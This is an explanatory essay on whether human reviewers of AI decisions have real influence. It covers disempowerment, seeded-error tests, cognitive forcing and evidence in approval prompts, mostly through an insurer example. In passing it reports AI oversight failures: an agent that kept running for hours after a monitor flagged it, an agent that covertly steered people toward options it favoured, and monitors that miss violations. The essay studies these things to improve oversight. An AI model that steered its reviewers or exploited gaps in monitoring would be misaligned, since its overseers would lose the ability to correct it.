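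This is a good defence of delegation, but it doesn't show that the employee's signature protects anyone. It also depends on the people who set the rules, whose own role can become nominal. A minister who signs AI-drafted regulations without understanding what they will do is in the same position as the employee, with far more at stake.

Those who set the rules also need to find out when a rule has failed. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suspects that such governments deal with failures internally, so the public never hears of them. The comparison doesn't show whether this is the reason or whether these countries have fewer failures. If Niu is right, voters may not demand changes to a rule that badly needs them.

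### Taking the decisions back

People can in principle reverse delegation that goes badly, as Poland did when it abandoned the software that sorted unemployed people into profiles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI can leave people unable to reverse the delegation. In this account, once human deliberation looks inefficient, governments delegate more, and people lose the capacity to judge the AI's decisions and so can no longer challenge them. People would keep their votes and formal authority, but these would have little effect. Each step is plausible, but the paper treats the outcome as more certain than the evidence allows.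 Studies of deskilling among experienced professionals, for example, have produced conflicting results.

Staffing may be a more immediate obstacle than lost skill. Suppose the insurer with 24,000 claims a day has cut its reviewers from 600 to 60 and then discovers a serious fault in its software. It can switch the software off the same day, but its 60 reviewers could judge only 2,400 claims a day, even if they still had the skill, and the backlog would grow by 21,600 claims every day. The insurer would still have the right to take the decisions back, but it would need months to do so.

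Davidson suggests that society can respond to such problems as they appear, because they develop slowly and AI could help solve them. That is reasonable for problems that visibly hurt people while they still have influence. It works less well if each step is profitable and the harm comes after the people affected have lost the power to object. An organisation can tell which situation it is in by asking how long it would take to become able to run without the AI, and whether it could survive until then.

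### Deferring to a better judge

Following better advice doesn't ordinarily make someone powerless. A patient who takes the medicine her doctor recommends is usually getting what she wants. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Deference counts only if it leads to one of these. Losing a skill doesn't automatically count either, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

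By that standard, an employee who knows that the software is usually right and approves its recommendations for that reason may not be disempowered. A colleague who believes that a patient should get a scan but approves the software's refusal because she fears blame is acting against her values, even though the two employees' approval logs would be identical.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs of three kinds of situational disempowerment. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that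 users had chosen to rate, users rated those with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average.

These were consumer chats, so we can't use the rates to estimate how many workplace reviewers act against their own judgment. The ratings suggest that people may not complain when an AI system leads them astray, so an employer shouldn't treat reviewers' contentment as evidence that they still have influence.

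The disempowerment argument can hold even if every individual deferral is sensible. Each patient may be right to trust the software, and each insurer right to hire fewer reviewers, while people as a group lose the bargaining power they had because they were needed. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the kind they measured, because it narrows the range of actions open to people. Even a person with accurate beliefs and authentic values may then be unable to act on them.

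### When the AI wants what people want

Davidson's more fundamental objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably serves the interests of the people it works for. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He also doubts that leaders with truthful AI advisers would let themselves gradually lose power. He can imagine everyone losing power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

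The answer depends largely on whose interests the AI serves. An insurer's software could do exactly what the insurer wants and still deny scans that patients need. Davidson largely agrees that most people could lose influence this way while owners and officials keep theirs. He and Kulveit's group disagree mainly about whether the people at the top would lose power too, which may not matter much to everyone else.

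*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes a middle position on government. It accepts that AI truly aligned with the public good would need less oversight. But it argues that when a decision trades one value against another, democratic approval supplies a legitimacy that no technical system can, however capable. It warns against "values laundering", in which an apparently neutral system hides a political choice. How much an insurer should spend to extend a dying patient's life is such a choice. A person who signs the software's answer without considering the question makes the laundering easier by giving that answer the appearance of human approval.

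A nominal reviewer adds little protection whether or not the AI is well aligned. She has almost nothing to correct if it is, and she won't notice a misaligned AI's bad decisions because she approves decisions without judging them.

### Will people's work be to control AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about human work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They compare this with factories, where most workers once did manual tasks and many now monitor machines, program robots and deal with breakdowns.

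They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse to human approval of each AI decision. They argue that in most settings, approving each decision gives up so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

Competition can put strong pressure on companies to give up careful review. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour. One insurer gives her 12 minutes for each claim, which costs $8, while its rival gives her 72 seconds, which costs 80 cents. If 3% of the software's recommendations are wrong and the careful reviewer catches 90% of them, the first insurer corrects 27 errors per 1,000 claims and spends an extra $7,200, or about $267 per correction. If the software improves until only 0.3% of its recommendations are wrong,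 each correction costs about $2,670. Unless an error costs the insurer more than that, careful review puts it at a disadvantage, even if the error would ruin a patient's health.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to punish companies that control their AI poorly. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a crash makes the news, whereas usually only the insurer and the patient know about a wrongly refused claim. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies cut corners on safety when others bear the consequences, and they want regulation to make the companies pay. In the insurance example, a $5,000 penalty for each wrongful refusal would make careful review worthwhile at either error rate, provided someone detected the wrongful refusals.

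Their optimism also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction would hold even if AI matched the best human forecasters, but people would then have no clear advantage.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* questions the comparison with factories. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't obvious what work they would move to if machines took over that as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look that far ahead, saying that people will be better able to anticipate the next stage once the world they describe has arrived.

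People whose job is to control AI could keep every kind of influence that a nominal reviewer loses. Suppose someone decides what an insurer's software should do, investigates its failures and can shut it down. The insurer needs her knowledge, and her judgment affects thousands of claims. But employers can automate control work too. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and an insurer that saw similar results might conclude it needs very few people to supervise its software.

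## Making human involvement real, and testing whether it is

An insurer that wants its claims employee to judge refusals, not just sign them, has to work out what she needs to do this and then check that she is using it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address the first task in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can reduce it only if four conditions hold.

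### Four conditions for effective oversight

Causal power means the person can change the outcome. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to see what to do. Self-control means she can choose an action and carry it through. Fitting intentions means she wants to do the job properly.

| Condition | What happens when the claims employee lacks it |
|---|---|
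| Causal power | She rejects a wrong refusal, but the file goes back into the queue until a colleague approves it |
| Epistemic access | She could stop the refusal, but she sees only a code and a recommendation, or never learned to assess a claim |
| Self-control | She knows what to look for, but after 300 similar files she clicks before reading |
| Fitting intentions | She sees that the refusal is wrong and could stop it, but her bonus depends on speed, so she lets it through |

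More of one condition can't make up for the lack of another, so training won't help an employee whose rejections have no effect. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if hardly anyone would want to press it. The claims employee may also have a real option that she is reluctant to use. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it.

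On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, which is another reason to blame an overloaded employee less. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't try to settle how much of each is enough, so an insurer could easily persuade itself that its reviewers have plenty.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider the whole arrangement of people, software and rules instead of a single reviewer. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* reports that writers in that debate came to agree that involving a person isn't enough to make that person effective.

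Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Claims software could likewise be right most of the time because it had learned which clinics send weak requests. It would then refuse a patient with a qualifying symptom because her clinic tends to send weak requests.

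Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose the insurer's engineers know that the software ignores doctors' letters but assume that the reviewers read them. The reviewers know that they answer for refusals but believe that the software has taken the letters into account. This arrangement fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands the flaw and feels responsible.

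Someone can have this kind of control without being close to the decision in time or space. A manager who understands the software and sets its rules months in advance could have it, so an insurer might meet both conditions without a reviewer for each claim. This favours steering by rules, but meaningful control can also serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon to carry out an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control. An insurer that deliberately built software to refuse valid claims would also have meaningful control of it. Sterz and colleagues would call a reviewer with that aim ineffective, because her intentions don't fit her role. Patients therefore need to know whose reasons the software follows, as well as whether anybody controls it.

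### Asking only a person who understands

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) proposed that an AI system should seek approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, and check that the person approving it understands the decision. She would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks before her approval counted, so the AI might need to teach her the background and then quiz her. Schulman thought developers could start on this with existing methods, and that it would already help protect people whose AI assistants spend their money or share their passwords.

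He also called the idea deeply flawed, because it would slow things down and companies would therefore face strong pressure to drop it. He was more worried that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI from doing work it should be able to do. He compared this with New York's subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A rule meant to preserve human judgment could instead protect jobs that don't involve any, and many of AI's benefits could be lost.

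The employee could also get full marks on a quiz about the AI's reasons when those reasons leave out the symptom in the doctor's letter. Persuasive explanations can also make people agree with wrong recommendations. It would be better to ask her what the letter reports and which clause of the plan applies, using questions that the AI did not write. Even then, passing would show only that she was able to judge the claim, and she might still approve the recommendation out of habit. If the lesson and quiz took ten minutes per claim, she could decide at most 48 claims in an eight-hour day.

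### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Seeded errors test both what reviewers do and what they understand. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using them to detect rubber-stamping.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for decisions that AI companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. Companies would report what share of deliberately flawed proposals their staff overrode. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has already tested automated monitors in this way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and people read about 50. (The planted command in Anthropic's Claude Code study tested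 hired programmers, not these reviewers.)

Other industries have long tested workers with cases whose answers are already known. US clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, or face sanctions. At many airports, software projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener if she finds one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. Looking for rare dangers all day evidently need not become a formality, at least when it is a trained person's main task and she often learns how she is doing.

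The score also depends on how bad the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of errors four points off. An insurer could report a high catch rate by planting obvious mistakes, so it should publish examples of them with the rate.

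### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether an employee catches 10% of errors or 50%. If it plants $n$ errors and each is equally hard to catch, the chance that she catches exactly $k$ of them is

$$\binom{n}{k} C^k (1-C)^{n-k},$$

where $C$ is her catch rate. The insurer chooses a pass mark somewhere between what the two kinds of reviewer would typically score.

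| Errors planted | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 10% reviewer passes | Chance that a 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 13 | 4 | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 6 | 1% | 2% |

Thirteen seeded errors are enough to keep both kinds of mistake below 5%. If the insurer plants one in every 100 claims, an employee who handles 400 claims a day will meet 13 in just over three days. One who handles 40 a day will need about 33 working days. The method can expose rubber-stamping quickly, but it is a poor way to rank competent reviewers. Telling a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from one who catches 50%, with the same confidence, would take about 265 seeded errors.

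The insurer also needs her false-alarm rate, to rule out random rejection, and can estimate it from ordinary claims. If 3% of the software's recommendations on those claims are wrong and she rejects 3% of all recommendations, her false-alarm rate can't be more than about 3.1%, even if every rejection was a mistake.

The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors get through. If she catches half the planted errors and nine real ones in a month, about nine more real errors have probably slipped past her. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The insurer must make sure a planted refusal never reaches a patient.

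### How planting errors changes the review

Seeded errors can improve the performance they measure. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared on a tenth of 250 screens. Students got better at finding the T on these screens when the researchers added 50 more, many or all with a T, and told them afterwards where it was. They still raised very few false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added screens helped mainly by making targets seem less rare.

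The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. An insurer that planted only cases with overlooked symptoms might train its staff to find such symptoms without making them any better at noticing a misread plan clause. Its test results would then improve, but few patients would benefit.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener who looks for odd images could score well and still miss a real weapon.

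Pistillo and colleagues also expect seeded tests to overstate how many errors people catch in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a role is nominal, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is substantive.

### Review time and the difficulty of the case

Employers' logs already hold some clues about whether reviewers are judging the AI's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the cases get harder. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree less as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake.

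Average review time can hide whether employees are judging claims or just approving them. Suppose two employees at an insurer both average three minutes per claim, and one claim in five is complicated. The first spends one minute on a simple claim and 11 on a complicated one, while the second spends three minutes on every claim. The first is more likely to be judging them. To make this comparison, the insurer needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as how long unhurried colleagues take on a sample of the same claims.

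These clues are less reliable than seeded errors. An experienced employee may recognise a hard case quickly, and anybody can leave a file open without reading it. Review times are better for ruling out judgment than for confirming it, since nobody can read a long medical file in 1.2 seconds.

### Gaming and surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such measures become less useful once people have a reason to aim for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the insurer pays staff by catch rate, they may reject more claims or warn each other about the planted errors. Managers can cheat too, by planting easy errors or announcing a test week. Somebody outside the claims department should therefore choose the errors. For similar reasons, Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors to examine what AI companies report.

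Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an employer could collect data to support oversight and later use it to evaluate performance. Yet some of the remedies they suggest, such as a break, a change of task or retraining after a missed seeded error, need individual results. One compromise would be to offer the employee a break without sending her score to her manager. If nearly everyone misses the seeded errors, the insurer should look first at the quota and the screen it has given them, because disciplining individuals won't fix either.

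### Errors that people catch but nobody corrects

A comment under the LessWrong post points out that seeded errors mostly test for failures that someone expects and can easily set up. They miss institutional failures, such as an organisation that won't respond because it fears liability, or responds too slowly to a problem its overseers correctly identified.

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. A test of the reviewer would count this as a catch, although the agent had hours to do more damage. The insurer should follow up some of the refusals its reviewers reject and record whether and when the patient got the scan.

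The test should also cover what happens before a case reaches a person. If only a quarter of wrong refusals reach the employee and she catches 80% of those, the insurer catches 20% overall. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout an AI company's agent activity and counting those that get past both the automated monitors and the people.

Comparing catch rates can help show which of the four conditions is missing. If the employee catches far more errors when she has the full file and plenty of time, she lacks epistemic access in her normal work. If her catch rate falls late in the day, the problem is more likely to be self-control. If she stops wrong payments but lets through wrong refusals that save the insurer money, her incentives may be the problem. If the errors she catches still reach patients, she lacks causal power.

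### Making people think before they follow the AI

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make people stop and think before they decide, such as doctors' checklists. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

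Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to ask for it. The table shows what people did when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
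| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Forcing reduced the harm done by wrong suggestions, but people would still have done much better on those questions without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Judging from these figures, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an insurer if following a wrong refusal does more harm than overturning a sound one.

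The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) reports similar resistance among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings considered its advice less useful.

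Later tests had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, got better results with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking about the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding. Also asking what would happen if a step changed may have made things worse. People found this what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose its safeguards by asking users might pick a less effective one.

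If employees had to decide every claim before seeing the software's recommendation, they would also lose most of the time it saves, since they would have to read each file. The insurer could instead hide the recommendation on a random tenth of claims. Employees would get some unassisted practice, and the insurer would learn how often their judgment differs from the software's. Nobody has shown that this is enough to keep them alert on the other nine-tenths.

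### Showing better evidence

In a November 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval prompt. Eighty volunteers reviewed an AI agent's requests, 20 with each version.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
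| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In one scenario, the user had asked the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent then proposed sending a file. The last version of the prompt quoted that instruction and stated that the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows, with links to the relevant log entries. It left the reviewer to decide whether sending the file would violate the instruction.

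People refused more requests of both kinds as the prompts improved, but they also got better at telling the two kinds apart. Sensitivity, calculated from the two rates, rose from about 1.3 with the simplest prompt to 1.8 with the last. Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. After statistical adjustment, organising the same facts better reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

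Some requests were unsafe because of several earlier steps. With both of the last two prompts, people approved 7 of 30 such requests, so one sentence about the consequence may not be enough to explain a long chain of steps. The sentence also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies these sentences detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning from it about the rest. When the monitor blocked actions itself, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A company with a monitor that good would have to explain what its reviewers add. They might notice a harm that the user's written instructions failed to rule out, but the study didn't test that.

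The last prompt took about twice as long as the first. For the programmer who would lose two hours to a harmful command, the extra 17 seconds are worthwhile only if more than about one request in 130 is harmful. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense when people see few of them and should refuse a fair share.

### Fewer decisions, rotation and unassisted practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting AI agents act alone within set limits and saving people's attention for decisions that need it. They also suggest grouping related actions into one review and using automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment. These recommendations are sensible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. Claude Code's users reject many more plans than individual commands, but Anthropic hasn't published how many bad plans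 they approve.

People don't necessarily judge more independently when a decision is more important. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured. Software that chooses the options, describes them and recommends one could still steer a reviewer who decides only once a week.

To deal with fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, which suggests that breaks might help but doesn't show that they restore attention. Regular work without AI should help preserve skill, since pilots flew better by hand if they had done so recently. It remains to be tested whether such practice makes people better at catching an AI system's mistakes.

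Some obvious remedies have worked poorly in studies of visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews experiments in which a compulsory delay before answering did not prevent this. A second reader helped in one study but not in another. In a more promising experiment, people picked the item that looked most like a target on every screen, whether or not they thought one was there. Rarity then made no difference, but the effect returned when they also had to say whether the item was a target.

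An insurer could borrow part of this idea by asking employees to pick the most doubtful claim in every ten and read it properly. They could no longer approve all ten without singling one out, though they might still approve the one they picked. This too would need testing, because medical files are much harder to compare at a glance than letters on a screen.

Mitchell and colleagues would also change the reviewer's job. They would choose reviewers who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving the AI's output, and remove targets that penalize careful reading. These changes address fitting intentions, which no prompt design can supply.

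### Accuracy, speed and human influence

Having people judge more independently can make decisions less accurate when the AI is better than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they worked through a case before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point gap between the two ways of using AI could be due to chance. But clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. A hospital that makes its doctors decide first may be giving up some accuracy to keep their judgment independent.

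The insurer faces a similar choice but must also consider speed. Suppose it has 400 claims a day and 12 of the software's recommendations are wrong. An employee who spends 72 seconds on each claim catches 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound recommendations. If she spends 12 minutes on each claim, she catches 90% and wrongly rejects 0.3%. The last row assumes the insurer can pick out 40 doubtful claims that contain 9 of the 12 errors.

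| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Claims a person really judges | Wrong outcomes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| One employee glances at every claim | 8 | Few | About 15 |
| Ten employees read every claim | 80 | 400 | About 2 |
| One employee reads the 40 doubtful claims | 8 | 40 | About 4 |

Glancing at every claim gives worse results than no review, but it is the cheapest way for the insurer to be able to say that a person approved each one. Reading only the 40 doubtful claims properly takes the same eight hours and is much better for patients, but the insurer could no longer say that a person approved them all.

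If a reviewer catches few of the errors planted to test her, even after the insurer has given her time, evidence and authority, removing her is more honest than keeping her. It is also safer if an automated check catches most of what she would have caught and the insurer can undo the remaining mistakes. Without her, patients would know that software had decided their claims, and engineers could no longer count on a later reviewer to find their errors.

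Some decisions shouldn't become automatic merely because reviewers are failing to judge them. If a wrong refusal could kill a patient before an appeal, the insurer should slow down enough for a person to judge the claim. Where the law requires a qualified person's judgment for a refusal, the insurer must do the same or pay the claim. For routine claims that software may lawfully decide, the insurer could state plainly in the refusal letter that no person reviewed the case and give the phone number of someone who can reverse the refusal. Reviewers could answer those calls instead of clicking through approvals, and may learn facts that the software never had.
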